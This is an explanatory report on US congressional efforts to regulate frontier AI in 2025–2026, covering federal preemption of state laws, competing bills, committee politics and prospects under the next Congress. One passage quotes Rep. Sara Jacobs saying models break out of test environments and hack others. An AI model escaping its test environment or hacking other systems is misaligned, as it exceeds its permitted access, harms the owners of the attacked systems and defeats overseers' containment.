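Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, did the most damage. Companies and many Republicans wanted one national rule. Obernolte said the Great American AI Act would build a clear federal framework that promotes innovation. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law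 and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Opponents replied that states act faster than Congress. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

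Opposition came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The June draft's sponsors tried to narrow the override, which would have applied for three years to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models and left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. But Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between federalizing a law and preempting it, and DLA Piper concluded that the wording could displace all three state laws.

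This left little room for a deal. The companies already had to obey California's law and would soon have to obey New York's, so they had little to gain from a federal law that added duties without preempting the state ones. Safety groups would benefit from a law with preemption only if it was clearly stronger than the state laws it replaced. A power to block or withdraw models might have made it strong enough, but that was the part many Republicans and the White House liked least.

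The second obstacle was fear of slowing American companies. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has worried since 2025 that too much regulation would discourage AI development, and has actively opposed state efforts to regulate frontier models. Obernolte's office argued that the FRONTIER Act would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Warner answered that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

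Warner was roughly right about access, since even 45 days is less than a fifth of the eight-month lead CAISI measured. The fear is more reasonable for the MONITOR Act, since an understaffed licensing office could take much longer, and for the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials slow development on purpose.

Hawley and Blumenthal had built their case in a Judiciary subcommittee, but the Senate sent their bill to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz, as chairman, could leave it off the agenda indefinitely. Even if the committee had approved it, Thune would have decided when, or whether, it reached the floor. Cruz and Thune were negotiating their own bill, and when their talks stalled, no rival bill advanced either. Cantwell, whose committee would have handled any bill they agreed on, was not part of the talks.

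Trump's June order had made clear that the White House preferred voluntary terms, and senators of his own party had little reason to spend a month on a bill he might veto. The accord then gave hesitant members a reason to wait to see whether the companies kept their promises. Companies that could already call themselves responsible also had less reason to press Congress to act quickly.

Supporters of a binding law thought it was a mistake to wait. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack others. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted developers to show that they had "done their homework" before wide release, and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Her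 support suggests that a Republican can both favour federal oversight and oppose preemption, though she is only one member of the House.

### What the new Congress could change

By early December the proposals had become stronger but less likely to pass that year. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft, and Don Beyer, its Virginia sponsor, had asked experts for comments. Schiff had just introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, but Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The revision pleased the safety groups but removed one of the bill's main attractions for Republicans. Hashim and colleagues considered the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

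The annual defence bill was the most plausible route for late action. Congress passes one nearly every December, and members often attach measures that could not pass alone. Republican leaders tried to add an override of state AI laws to the bill in late 2025 and gave up when too few members supported it. A narrow provision, such as a duty to give the National Security Agency early access to models, would fit the defence bill much better than a licensing system. It is unclear whether the bill for fiscal 2027 will include any power to test or block models.

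Every bill that has not become law will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. That includes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Warner's bills, the kill-switch bill, the MONITOR Act, both versions of the FRONTIER Act and the bill to put CAISI into law. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text a few days later, but it will need a new number, new cosponsors and a new committee vote. The Cantwell framework and the SAFE AI outline will not lapse, since neither was a bill.

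Democrats will control both chambers from January and will choose the committee chairs. Cantwell could return to the head of the Commerce Committee, where a bill like hers would get a hearing and probably a vote. Trahan, Lieu, Jacobs and Beyer will be in the House majority. Committees could also subpoena the unpublished testing framework or the evidence behind the June order without Trump's consent, and Congress would learn a good deal about whether the voluntary system works.

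Passing a law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the Democrats will almost certainly need Republican votes, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. An emergency power to suspend a model, with a hearing and an expiry date, seems to have the best prospects. Republicans have already sponsored two versions of it, Anthropic has proposed a third, and after June 2026 even companies that dislike regulation have a reason to want the rules in writing. A law requiring a licence for every frontier model would need either a different president or an accident serious enough to change Trump's mind.
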